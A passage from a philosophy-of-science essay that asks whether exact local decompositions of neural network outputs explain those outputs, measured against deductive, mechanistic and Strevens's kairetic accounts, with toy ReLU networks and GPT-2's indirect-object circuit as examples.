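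Other methods compare the actual input with another input, called a baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes two of the most common, SHAP and integrated gradients, as "complete", meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up each input's effect along the way. In the larger-of-two network, a baseline of (0, 0) gives contributions of 3 and 0 for the input (3, 1). A baseline of (0, 2), where the output is 2, gives +1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the difference of 1. So the same method gives different exact answers for different baselines.

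Researchers have tried to single out one method by adding requirements. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) found problems with earlier claims that such requirements leave only one option, and restored the claims with an extra axiom. Under this axiom, no input feature may receive a negative contribution if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. This resembles a cost-sharing rule that nobody's share may be negative, which is reasonable for dividing something up but does not come from how any network computes its output.

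The situation is much better for ReLU networks. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) arranges the local map as a matrix with a column for each input coordinate and one for the biases, so that each row adds up to the network's score for one class. Armenta proved that, apart from exceptional inputs, this matrix depends only on the function the network computes near the input, so two networks with different architectures have the same matrix if they compute the same function there. Conversely, if no input coordinate is zero, the matrix determines the local function.

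The extra column is there because a list with one number per input cannot, in general, both determine the output and stay the same throughout a region, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Each region has a slope for every input and also a constant, and the list has no entry for the constant.

Armenta's result shows that a region helps by supplying other inputs that can rule out wrong maps. At (5, 2), a second input from the region, the map (1, 0) correctly gives 5, while (0.9, 0.3) gives 5.1 and (0, 3) gives 6. A transformer has no region in which to make this comparison. Even for ReLU networks, a decomposition isn't explanatory just because it is the only candidate, and Armenta makes no claim about how well the matrix shows which inputs mattered.

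### Could the fixed weights be the law?

A defender of the deductive-nomological model can treat the network's full formula, rather than the local map, as the law, because the weights stay the same for every input. The local map could then be a step in the deduction. Erasmus and colleagues do this for their breast-density network, counting its weights among the law-like premises, along with the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class.

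This version does well on prediction, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can deduce the output for any input in advance. The local map of a ReLU network also allows predictions, but only for inputs in its region. The detached Jacobian yields the output only for the input at which it was computed.

It is harder to show that a formula for one network is a law. Hempel and Oppenheim imagined a basket that contains only red apples. "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and universal, but it does not explain why any one of the apples is red. They concluded that a fundamental law must not refer to a particular object, but that a derivative law, such as a law of free fall on the moon, may do so if it follows from fundamental ones.

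Like the law about the moon, the network's formula holds for new cases, since any new input produces the output that the formula gives, whereas a green apple does not turn red when someone puts it in the basket. To count as a derivative law, though, the formula would also have to follow from something more basic. The obvious candidate is "Anything with these weights and this architecture turns each input into this output". That sentence mentions no particular network, but it is a truth of mathematics, because the output follows by arithmetic from the weights and the input.

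Hempel and Oppenheim did not allow this. They let general truths of logic count as laws, but required that the explanandum not follow from the particular facts alone. The law of gravitation and the statement "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" do not explain why Mary is blonde, because the statement about Mary already implies it without the law. A network's output is far less obvious from the particular facts, since deriving it can take billions of multiplications, but the supposed law is still not needed to derive it.

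One could instead deduce the output from the laws of physics and the state of the hardware, and this would satisfy the deductive model of explanation. But the deduction would explain why the machine did its arithmetic correctly, and it would not involve the contributions at all.

Many philosophers would say that this standard for laws is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel never found a satisfactory definition of a law. Biologists use Mendel's law of segregation in explanations even though it has exceptions. Under this law, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. Woodward holds that such generalisations can explain things without being laws, while Mitchell counts them as laws. On either view, a network's formula could help to explain its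 output, which seems reasonable because the formula has no exceptions as long as the computer works properly.

Even so, this does little to show that the decomposition explains the output. If the weights and the input entail the output, the deduction can go through without the local map, and any explanation comes from the formula. The deductive model also gives no reason to prefer the formula to a gigantic lookup table, since the output follows as validly from a row of the table as from the weights. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, points out that a function linking every possible input to its exact output is as general as a generalisation about a network can be, yet it makes a poor explanation.

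### Deductions that do not explain

A deduction from an undisputed law can still fail to explain. In the standard example, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but this does not explain why the pole is that tall. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, repeat the usual criticism that the deductive model of explanation confuses what one can derive with the direction in which explanation runs.

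Similarly, one can use the bank's formula to deduce from the applicant's score of −1 and her debt of 20,000 that her income is (−1 + 5) / 0.1 = 40 thousand. The deduction is valid, but her score isn't the reason she earns that much.

Buijsman considers an algorithm that calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows. A pole's shadow explains the algorithm's output, even though it does not explain the pole's height. Similarly, if a medical network infers a disease from a symptom, the symptom explains the prediction, while the disease explains the symptom. An overseer who confuses these two directions of explanation could think that the reason for the network's prediction is also the reason for the patient's illness.

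Another standard example concerns irrelevant facts. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills are not why he does not become pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon as saying that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

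For the bank, an argument of this kind could begin "Every applicant who earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and applies on a Tuesday scores −1". An exact decomposition would leave out the day, because the only facts it uses about the applicant are the network's inputs. But it can still include other irrelevant facts. In the larger-of-two network at (3, 1), the output is (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂, so *x*₂ cancels out. The decomposition also lists the weights of the third unit, which is off. The output would still be 3 if *x*₂ were raised to 2, or if the weight on the third unit's output were any other number.

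Erasmus and colleagues respond to a similar example, in which a witch hexes salt by touching it with her wand. An explanation of why the salt dissolves is worse if it includes irrelevant claims about the hex, but they think it is still an explanation. They also deny that the complexity of accurate networks is irrelevant in the way the hex is. This is plausible for a network as a whole, because each unit may matter for some input, but much less plausible for a single output, as the third unit shows. A valid deduction doesn't show which details mattered, so finding them requires a separate test of relevance.

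### What gives the explanation a direction?

Critics of the deductive-nomological model usually appeal to causation. A flagpole causes its shadow, and pills do not cause men to avoid pregnancy. Neural networks seem to fit this causal account easily, and Erasmus and colleagues describe feeding a mammogram into a network as a causal process.

Buijsman disagrees in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, arguing that a network is an abstract mathematical object and that software in general is a specification many different machines can carry out. On this view, causation strictly speaking occurs only in the machine, where electrical charges affect one another, and not in the function. A hardware fault shows the difference between the two. If a faulty chip returns 7 for the input (3, 1), the machine has made a mistake, but the correct output of the larger-of-two network is still 3.

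If Buijsman is right, causes within the network cannot give its explanations a direction, and people can read an equation both ways. Buijsman considers a proposal by Baron and colleagues, who point out that the input determines the output but not the reverse. For instance, the inputs (3, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 3) all give 3. Lange objected that this difference tends to disappear once someone fills in enough detail. If a mother shares 23 strawberries among three children, each child gets 7 and 2 are left over, but one can work back from that result to the 23 strawberries just as easily. Buijsman adds that some tools calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output. Given a fixed way of measuring the change, they return a single answer, so output and input can determine each other.

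Buijsman's own solution appeals to the order of execution. A program calculates some values from others, and earlier values cannot depend on later ones. Changing the applicant's income changes her score, but overwriting the score afterwards does not change her income. Buijsman can therefore reject the reversed deduction about her income as an explanation without treating the network itself as a cause.

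However, some explanations of a network don't involve an order of execution. Buijsman discusses a theorem showing that no system can simultaneously satisfy three common statistical definitions of fairness between two groups, except in special cases. The theorem could explain why an auditor finds that the bank's network violates at least one of these definitions, but it doesn't describe a sequence of steps. Like Lange, Buijsman accepts that different explanations may get their direction from different sources.

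The order of execution is a problem for exact local decompositions because a network computes its gates from the input before using them to compute the output, whereas the decomposition starts with the gates already set. The applicant's +4 from income depends on a multiplier of 0.1, which the network calculated from her debt, and an account that followed the order of execution would have to include that step. The detached Jacobian leaves out more, because it merges all the layers into one matrix per token, and nobody can read the order of the layers from the result. The order of execution also doesn't settle which facts are relevant, because the third unit in the larger-of-two network does its calculation before the output appears, whether the unit turns out to be on or off.

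## Does the decomposition describe the mechanism?

Many philosophers who gave up on the deductive model turned to mechanisms. On their account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of the system behind it, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce it. An exact local decomposition can fall short of this standard even though it is computed from the network's own weights and gate values, because the calculation can merge the parts or leave out some of what they do.

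The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects several definitions of a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, finds that such definitions differ more in wording than in content. On all of them, a description explains something by conveying how it works.

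A mechanism differs from an aggregate because what it does depends on how its parts are organised. A pile of sand weighs as much as its grains combined, however they are arranged, but clock parts keep time only when they are assembled correctly. The bank's network is not an aggregate, since income added four points to the applicant's score only because of her debt. An exact local decomposition makes the network look like one by writing its output as a sum, and fixing the multiplier removed the interaction between income and debt from the list of terms.

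The encyclopedia also lists mathematical relations among things that are not mechanisms. This could rule out neural networks if, as Buijsman argues, they are mathematical objects. But a running network carries out a series of steps, and researchers can overwrite the result of any step and see how later steps change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore treats a run of a language model as a causal model, which seems to be all the mechanistic account requires.

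### Which parts belong to a mechanism?

When someone taps the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, the worm backs away, but only some of its neurons contribute to this response. In 2007 Craver proposed the mutual manipulability test for identifying which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if it lies within the system, if changing what the part does changes the phenomenon, and if changing the phenomenon changes what the part does.

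Critics objected that a whole cannot cause what its own parts do, so the test seems to ask for an impossible experiment. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, responded by treating the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input (the tap) to an output (the retreat). The test then consists of three ordinary causal experiments:

- Silence the neuron, tap the worm and see whether it still retreats.
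- Stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm retreats.
- Tap the worm and record whether the neuron fires.

If the worm stays put in the first experiment and retreats in the second, and the neuron fires in the third, then the neuron lies causally between the tap and the retreat. Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the neuron to do the same kind of thing, at similar strengths, in all of the experiments. Extreme stimulation, for example, can make the neuron fire fast enough to kill it, but brushing the worm with a hair never does. Kistler (2025) continues the dispute in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, returning to the original objection and examining two proposals for testing relevance empirically.

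The same experiments work on the network that returns the larger of two inputs. Its third unit is on whenever *x*₂ is negative. At (1, −2) the units output 3, 0 and 2, and the network returns 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. Deleting the third unit changes the answer to 3, so the unit belongs to the mechanism for finding the larger number. At (3, 1) the unit outputs 0, and deleting it changes nothing. Forcing it to output 2 would lower the answer from 3 to 1, but the unit never outputs 2 for that input, so this experiment violates the matching condition. The third unit is therefore part of the mechanism behind the network's general ability, but not behind its output at (3, 1).

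### One matrix or many layers

A different network with three ReLU units also returns the larger of two inputs:

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(−*x*₁)

At (3, 1) the new network's units output 0, 3 and 0, while the original's output 2, 1 and 0. The original network calculates how much larger the first number is than the second and adds the difference to the second. The new one passes the first number through and adds nothing to it. Yet both have the local map (1, 0). Armenta proved that such a map depends only on the function near the input. This helps anyone looking for a unique decomposition, but it also means that a mechanist can't tell from the map which mechanism produced the output.

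Even the zero in (1, 0) can come from different mechanisms. In the original network, *x*₂ passes through the first two units and its contributions cancel, while in the new network the only unit that receives *x*₂ is off.

Craver and Kaplan call a model "phenomenal" if it describes a mechanism's inputs, outputs and what modulates it, but not its relevant internal causal structure. Such a model redescribes the phenomenon without explaining how it works, like saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power. To explain the mechanism, a model needs variables that correspond to the mechanism's parts or activities, and dependencies that correspond to causal relations among them. The detached Jacobian is a phenomenal model, even though researchers calculate it from internal weights, because its entries link input numbers directly to output numbers and it describes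 only one input.

A decomposition that keeps the layers separate describes the mechanism much better. For (3, 1), it lists the units' outputs, which are 2, 1 and 0, and the weight each one receives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at every layer, over some distribution of inputs. The combined matrix matches only the output, while the layer-by-layer decomposition also matches every activation.

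That match is easy to get for one input, however, since a recording of the activations would have it too, as would a chain of trick matrices like *M*, one per layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an algorithm that someone could run, and the layer-by-layer decomposition can fail when run on another input. With its gates still set for (3, 1), the original network at (1, 3) gives −2 and 3 for its first two units instead of 0 and 3, so the match fails in the first layer. Recalculating the gates would fix this, but that means running the network again.

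Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a model has a unique ideal explanation that faithful accounts match. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one true way to divide a network. Biologists describe mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules, and a part at one level may contain a whole mechanism at the next. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The combined matrix does poorly even on this more permissive view, because it offers no parts to intervene on.

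### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

Keeping the layers separate still leaves the gates unexplained. The clearest case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time.

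GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head computes its own attention weights and uses them to copy information between tokens. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that mattered. They ran the model on one sentence, but replaced a head's output along a chosen path with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model then favored Mary over John by less, that path mattered. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

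The heads nearest the output, the Name Movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it. They depend on four S-Inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), which read from the second "John" and lower the Name Movers' attention to that name. The S-Inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

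The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including some that push against the right answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's usual lead for the right name. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause more errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model's error rate rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When they repeated "John" once more instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but a successful prediction about new sentences is still good evidence for the circuit.

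A decomposition that freezes the attention weights leaves out the most important step in this procedure. The Name Movers already give "Mary" a high weight, so the decomposition traces the answer from "Mary" through the Name Movers to the output. The S-Inhibition heads act by changing the Name Movers' attention weights, which the decomposition takes as given, so it cannot account for that effect or for the second "John" that triggered it. The decomposition correctly shows that the model gave "Mary" a high weight and copied it, but omits how the model picked Mary over John, which was the task.

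### Does more detail help?

The amount of detail in a decomposition may not make up for this gap, because philosophers disagree about whether detail improves mechanistic explanations. They often use the Hodgkin–Huxley model of how neurons fire as an example. The model includes channels in the cell membrane that open and close, but omits the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver concluded that the model is only a "mechanism sketch". Levy, Chirimuuta, Batterman and Rice, among others, replied that leaving out detail can improve an explanation or at least do it no harm.

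Craver and Kaplan answered in 2020 that mechanists had never claimed that more detail is always better. An explanation of how something works needs some detail about the mechanism, and a complete one includes all and only the relevant parts, activities and organisation. An incomplete model can still explain, and how complete it should be depends on its purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treating completeness as a norm might still seem to encourage scientists who collect ever finer data about irrelevant features of a system.

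By Craver and Kaplan's standard, a layer-by-layer decomposition with fixed gates includes irrelevant detail, namely units that are off and weights that don't affect the output, and omits the relevant computation that set the gates. The three-step procedure for finding the indirect object has almost no detail by comparison, but it includes the step that selects between the names.

Hodgkin and Huxley's model has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover what opens the channels at the molecular level. But its equations describe how the channels' opening varies with voltage, whereas a decomposition with fixed gates doesn't describe how the gates vary. The indirect-object circuit is also a sketch. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers, although GPT-2 small needs those after the first layer to do the task. They also found that removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the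 full model very differently.

### Decomposing the gates

A defender of exact decompositions can reply that the gates can be decomposed too. The applicant's multiplier was 0.1 because 0.2 − 0.005 × 20 = 0.1. Adding this line to her list restores the second effect of her debt. In a transformer, each gate depends only on earlier layers, so someone who keeps decomposing gates will eventually reach the input.

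This reply shows that fixed gates do not permanently prevent us from describing the mechanism of a single run. But it replaces the single sum over the input with separate lists for the output and for every gate, and most of the gates hardly matter. The attention weights also come from a softmax over scores, and each score multiplies a query from the token that receives information by a key from the token that supplies it. Anyone who wants a single credit for each part of the input therefore has to choose how to divide products, as with the bank's formula.

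In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) introduce UNPACK, a method that makes these choices and traces credit through the gates. It treats each attention head and MLP layer as a lookup that computes scores, turns them into gates (which Chen and colleagues call selections), and uses the gates to weight a set of values. These values belong to tokens in a head and to units in an MLP layer. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read.

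UNPACK records the gates from one run and holds them fixed. It starts with each component's contribution to the score of the predicted token and passes this credit backwards. If two tokens contribute 3 and 2 to a head's output, the first token receives 60 per cent of the head's credit. UNPACK splits that share equally among the components that supplied the value, the query and the key. The query and key determine the gate, so the components that supplied them receive 40 of the 60 percentage points, whereas Golden's method would send all 60 through the value.

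Nothing in the network requires this equal split. UNPACK's credits also don't add up exactly. Suppose two components add +10 and −9 to a score, and one unit of credit must be divided between them. Strictly proportional shares would be +10 and −9, and over many layers such numbers can grow without limit. UNPACK therefore divides by a larger number, which makes the shares about +0.66 and −0.59, so most of the credit disappears. Chen and colleagues tried the strictly proportional version on 15 short prompts and found that it ranked the input tokens no better than chance. With the larger divisor, the ranking passed their test on every prompt. The sample is small, but in this test the version that preserved the total credit was useless for identifying which tokens mattered.

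### How UNPACK compares with interventions

Chen and colleagues first tested whether their scores predict the effect of removing a component's influence. They scored each component by how strongly it affects the gates of later attention heads or MLP layers, averaged over 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to the later heads or MLP layers and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within layers between the scores and this decline was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly.

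These correlations are strong, but they do not test UNPACK's account of a single output. They concern average influence over many sentences, and UNPACK calculates the scores before it passes any credit backwards. The researchers also chose about five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, which makes a clear ranking easier to find.

The indirect-object task is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues had identified three connections and established whether each runs through queries, keys or values. Over 100 prompts, UNPACK recovered all three. The S-Inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries and appeared there every time, but ranked only tenth among the inputs to their keys. Frozen attention leaves out this connection to the queries, but UNPACK recovered it without changing anything in the model.

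However, the rankings exclude heads in the model's first layer, which received a great deal of credit everywhere. To find out why, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on sentences with three different names, so there was no repeated name to detect. The table gives each head's average share of the credit in both cases. Heads are written as layer and number, counting from zero.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Feeds into | With the task | Without the task |
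|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | Name Movers | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition heads | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | Induction heads | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| 0.8 | None | Name Movers | 13.26% | 13.61% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition heads | 10.82% | 14.65% |

Head 0.8 has nine times as much credit as head 8.6, but its credit does not depend on the task. Chen and colleagues compare such heads to a bias, a constant that a layer adds to every input. Someone who saw only the credits for the Mary sentence could not tell the two kinds of head apart. Comparing the two cases helps, but not always. For example, head 0.1 helps detect repeated names, but it got more credit when no name was repeated. For another task, predicting a later year, Chen and colleagues had no matched sentences to compare.

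Chen and colleagues also examined credit at the level of tokens. With their method, a name received 23.9 per cent of the positive credit for its own prediction in sentences without a repeated name. For a repeated name, this fell to 7.3 per cent, as one would expect if the model suppresses repetitions. With CP-LRP, which holds attention fixed, the share fell from 73.9 to 26.2 per cent. Credit computed with frozen attention therefore still reflects the lower weight the model gave the repeated name, but it doesn't show which heads were responsible. Nobody knows the correct figures, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that theirs are better.

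### Contribution and causal effect

A contribution is a share of the output the model produced, while a causal effect is how much the output would change under an intervention. Wang and colleagues found a large gap between the two when they removed all the Name Movers. These heads had contributed most to the right answer, but removing them reduced its lead over the wrong answer by only 5 per cent, because other heads that normally contributed little compensated.

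*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that a component's direct contribution and the effect of removing it correlate much less than one would expect. Later components can compensate for the removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation, or self-repair, as the change in the score minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution. Suppose component A adds 4 to a score, and a later component B adds 3 minus half of A's output. B then adds 1, and the score is 5. Without A, B adds 3, so the score falls by 2 although A had contributed 4. The self-repair is −2 − (−4) = 2.

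In this example, B was already opposing A, and removing A ended the opposition without B having to detect any damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in real networks works this way. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. For 68 of the 81 later directions they studied, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. They call the 52 that moved against the signal counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

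Deleting a part can therefore make it look less important than it is. This is a problem for the mutual manipulability test as well as for decompositions. Craver and colleagues offer their test only as a sufficient condition, so a part that fails it because of a backup may still belong to the mechanism. The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the missing activity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit scored lower when the replacement activations came from individual sentences instead of an average. So a part's contribution can be correct even when it doesn't match the effect of removing the part. Because the two can differ, a reviewer who wants to know what would have prevented an output can't simply look for the largest contribution.

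### Explaining the organisation of the whole

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook object to explaining networks piece by piece, with a separate method for each question and context. They accept that such methods can explain particular outputs, but argue that safety requires knowing how a network's components work together, which one cannot infer even from many such explanations.

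One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An explanation of that one output could point to the label but couldn't show why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words. Those neurons explain the mistake and let researchers predict similar mistakes with other labels.

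Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the search for mechanistic explanations as decomposition, localisation and recomposition: dividing the system's work into functions, finding the parts that perform them, and putting the parts back together. Kästner and Crook illustrate all three steps with the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found that it detects curves by finding short line segments, joining these into lines and early curves, and then building full curves. The curve-detecting circuit has about 50,000 parameters. To check their account, Olah's team set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same plan, and it responded to images in much the same way.

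An exact local decomposition would fail this check because it can be used to rebuild only a single output. However, a computer can produce such a decomposition in seconds for a short prompt. Kästner and Crook concede that finding a network's organisation takes far more time, money and skill, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

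## Which details of the computation made a difference?

Craver and Kaplan want a mechanistic explanation to include all and only the relevant parts, so they need a way to tell which parts are relevant. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed one, the kairetic account, in the 2008 book *Depth*. It starts with a full causal account of an event and removes everything that made no difference to whether the event happened. An exact local decomposition looks like a good starting point for this method because it lists every contribution to an output.

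### From a causal model to a kernel

In *Mackie Remixed* (2007), Strevens describes a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. Almost every physical influence in the room, down to the gravitational pull of the people in it, slightly alters the path of some shard, but very few determine whether the jar breaks. Strevens says in his short essay *Depth* (2011) that a good causal explanation leaves out details that affect only how an event happens.

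The procedure has three steps:

1. Write down a causal model, which is a set of true statements that together entail the event. The derivation has to follow the causal process, so it cannot run from an effect back to its cause.
2. Remove every statement that the entailment does not need.
3. Replace each remaining statement with the loosest version that still entails the event.

For the jar, the model includes how the prince threw the ball, where the jar stood, the fact that nothing got in the way, and what the laws of physics imply about such a throw. The second step removes the ball's color. The third replaces the ball's exact speed with "fast enough to break the jar".

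Removing a statement is different from denying it. If Strevens removes the statement about gravity from the model, gravity could be strong enough to pull the ball to the floor. The remaining statements then don't entail that the jar breaks, so gravity made a difference. The experiments on GPT-2 small instead replaced a head's output with a definite value. In the network that returns the larger of its two inputs, the third unit outputs 0 at (3, 1), so setting it to 0 changes nothing. But if we leave the unit's output open, the network's output is 3 minus an unknown number. By Strevens's test, then, the fact that the unit is off makes a difference, as does the fact that nobody caught the cannonball.

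Strevens calls the end product of this procedure an explanatory kernel. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the procedure has to balance three qualities. Generality is the range of possible systems the model would be true of. This is wider than the generality an overseer needs for prediction, which concerns actual cases. Accuracy is how closely the model's conclusion matches what happened. Cohesion requires the model to cover only causally similar ways of producing the event.

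The title of one section of the book, "Laplacean Blindness", refers to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. It could predict where each shard of the jar would land, but its calculation uses every influence in the same way and doesn't distinguish the prince's throw from the faint pull of a bystander. On the kairetic account, such an observer has all the facts that go into the explanation but still has to work out which of them made a difference.

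Similarly, someone with a network's weights and an input can compute every activation and still not know which ones mattered. Even finding the kernel wouldn't quite be enough for understanding. Strevens (2024) argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that a person must also grasp the explanation, which roughly means being able to recognise instances of the properties it mentions.

### The larger of two inputs

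At (3, 1) the larger-of-two network returns 3. A causal model of this run contains the two input values and the network's weights.

If we take the network as given, we can consider removing only the two statements about the input. Strevens calls background that is taken as given a framework. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, gives the example of asking why a man survived, given that he was poisoned. The poisoning is part of the framework, and the antidote he drank made the difference.

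Suppose we want to explain why the output exceeded 2. The second and third units together always pass on *x*₂, and the first unit adds at least *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the output is never lower than *x*₁. We can therefore drop the statement that *x*₂ is 1. We then reach the kernel by loosening "*x*₁ is 3" to "*x*₁ exceeds 2", which is as far as we can loosen it.

Given that *x*₁ exceeded 2, the local map made no difference to whether the output did. At (3, 5), the map is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), but *x*₁ and the output both still exceed 2.

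To explain why the output was exactly 3, we must keep the statement that *x*₁ is 3. We can't drop the statement about *x*₂, because if *x*₂ were 5, the output would be 5. The most we can do is weaken it to say that *x*₂ is at most 3. The decomposition multiplies *x*₂ by zero, so this difference-maker is missing from the sum. It appears only in the gate of the first unit, which is on because *x*₂ is smaller than *x*₁.

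| What we want to explain | Contributions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The output exceeds 2 | 3 and 0 | *x*₁ > 2 |
| The output is exactly 3 | 3 and 0 | *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ ≤ 3 |
| The output is below 4 | 3 and 0 | *x*₁ < 4 and *x*₂ < 4 |

The contributions are the same in every row, but the kernels differ. If an alarm sounds at 4, the low value of *x*₂ is as important as the low value of *x*₁ in explaining why it stayed silent.

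For a ReLU network, a decomposition is a good starting point as long as it comes with the region where it holds. The region around (3, 1) contains the inputs where *x*₂ is positive and smaller than *x*₁. If *x*₁ is 3, *x*₂ lies between 0 and 3 in this region, which is already close to the kernel for an output of exactly 3. Adding the neighbouring region with the same map, where *x*₂ is negative, and the boundaries of both regions gives the rest.

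Smooth gates are harder to work with, as the bank's refusal shows. We can't loosen the statement about the applicant's debt while keeping her multiplier at 0.1, because the multiplier is 0.1 only if her debt is exactly 20,000. We have to replace 0.1 with the formula that produced it. With her income still at 40,000, her score is then 8 − 0.45 × debt, in thousands, and any debt above about 17,800 leads to a refusal, instead of any debt above 16,000 as a fixed multiplier would imply.

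A transformer's attention weights, sigmoids and root mean squares are all gates of this kind. Their exact values contain so much information about the input that loosening the other statements while keeping the gates fixed would gain very little.

### What cohesion is for

The condition "*x*₁ or *x*₂ exceeds 2" is more general than "*x*₁ exceeds 2". It is also true at (3, 1) and also entails an output above 2. But it covers exactly the inputs whose output exceeds 2, so it does little more than restate the fact we want to explain, and it leaves out that *x*₁ was the large input. We could make the same mistake in explaining a broken window by saying that either a rock or a sonic boom had reached the glass.

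Strevens uses cohesion to exclude such disjunctions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the different ways of realising a model must be neighbours in a space that fundamental physics provides, and rock impacts and sonic booms are not. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, adds that we must compare whole processes, not only how they begin, because a rock thrown slightly harder might miss the window and still shatter it with a sonic boom.

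Requiring cohesion works well for a network that computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), which is the absolute value of *x*. At *x* = 3 the output exceeds 2, and the condition "*x* is above 2 or below −2" guarantees that it does. A gradual move from 3 to −3 passes through 0, where the output is 0. The two halves of the condition are therefore not connected, and cohesion leaves only "*x* is above 2".

This test does not exclude the disjunction for the larger-of-two network, because the runs in which *x*₁ or *x*₂ exceeds 2 are all connected. For example, we can move from (3, 1) to (3, 3) and then to (1, 3), and the output stays at 3 while the units' values change gradually. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens regards a test of this kind as necessary but not sufficient for cohesion, so some further standard of similarity is needed.

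The on-off pattern of the units is one candidate for a detail that made a difference. It separates (3, 1), where the first unit is on, from (1, 3), where it is off. But it also separates (3, 1) from (3, 5). Both points satisfy the condition "*x*₁ exceeds 2", so the kernel would have to include *x*₂ again to distinguish them. A change in the pattern can also be trivial. Between (3, 2.9) and (3, 3.1), the first unit switches off, but its output only falls from 0.1 to 0.

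Hall would look for the standard in how people organise their knowledge, not in physics. A sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5 looks confusing until someone writes it in rows of four. The columns are then the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. The sequence now makes sense, although nobody has learned a new fact about it. Hall suggests that causal processes count as similar if grouping them together helps us state informative generalisations that apply widely.

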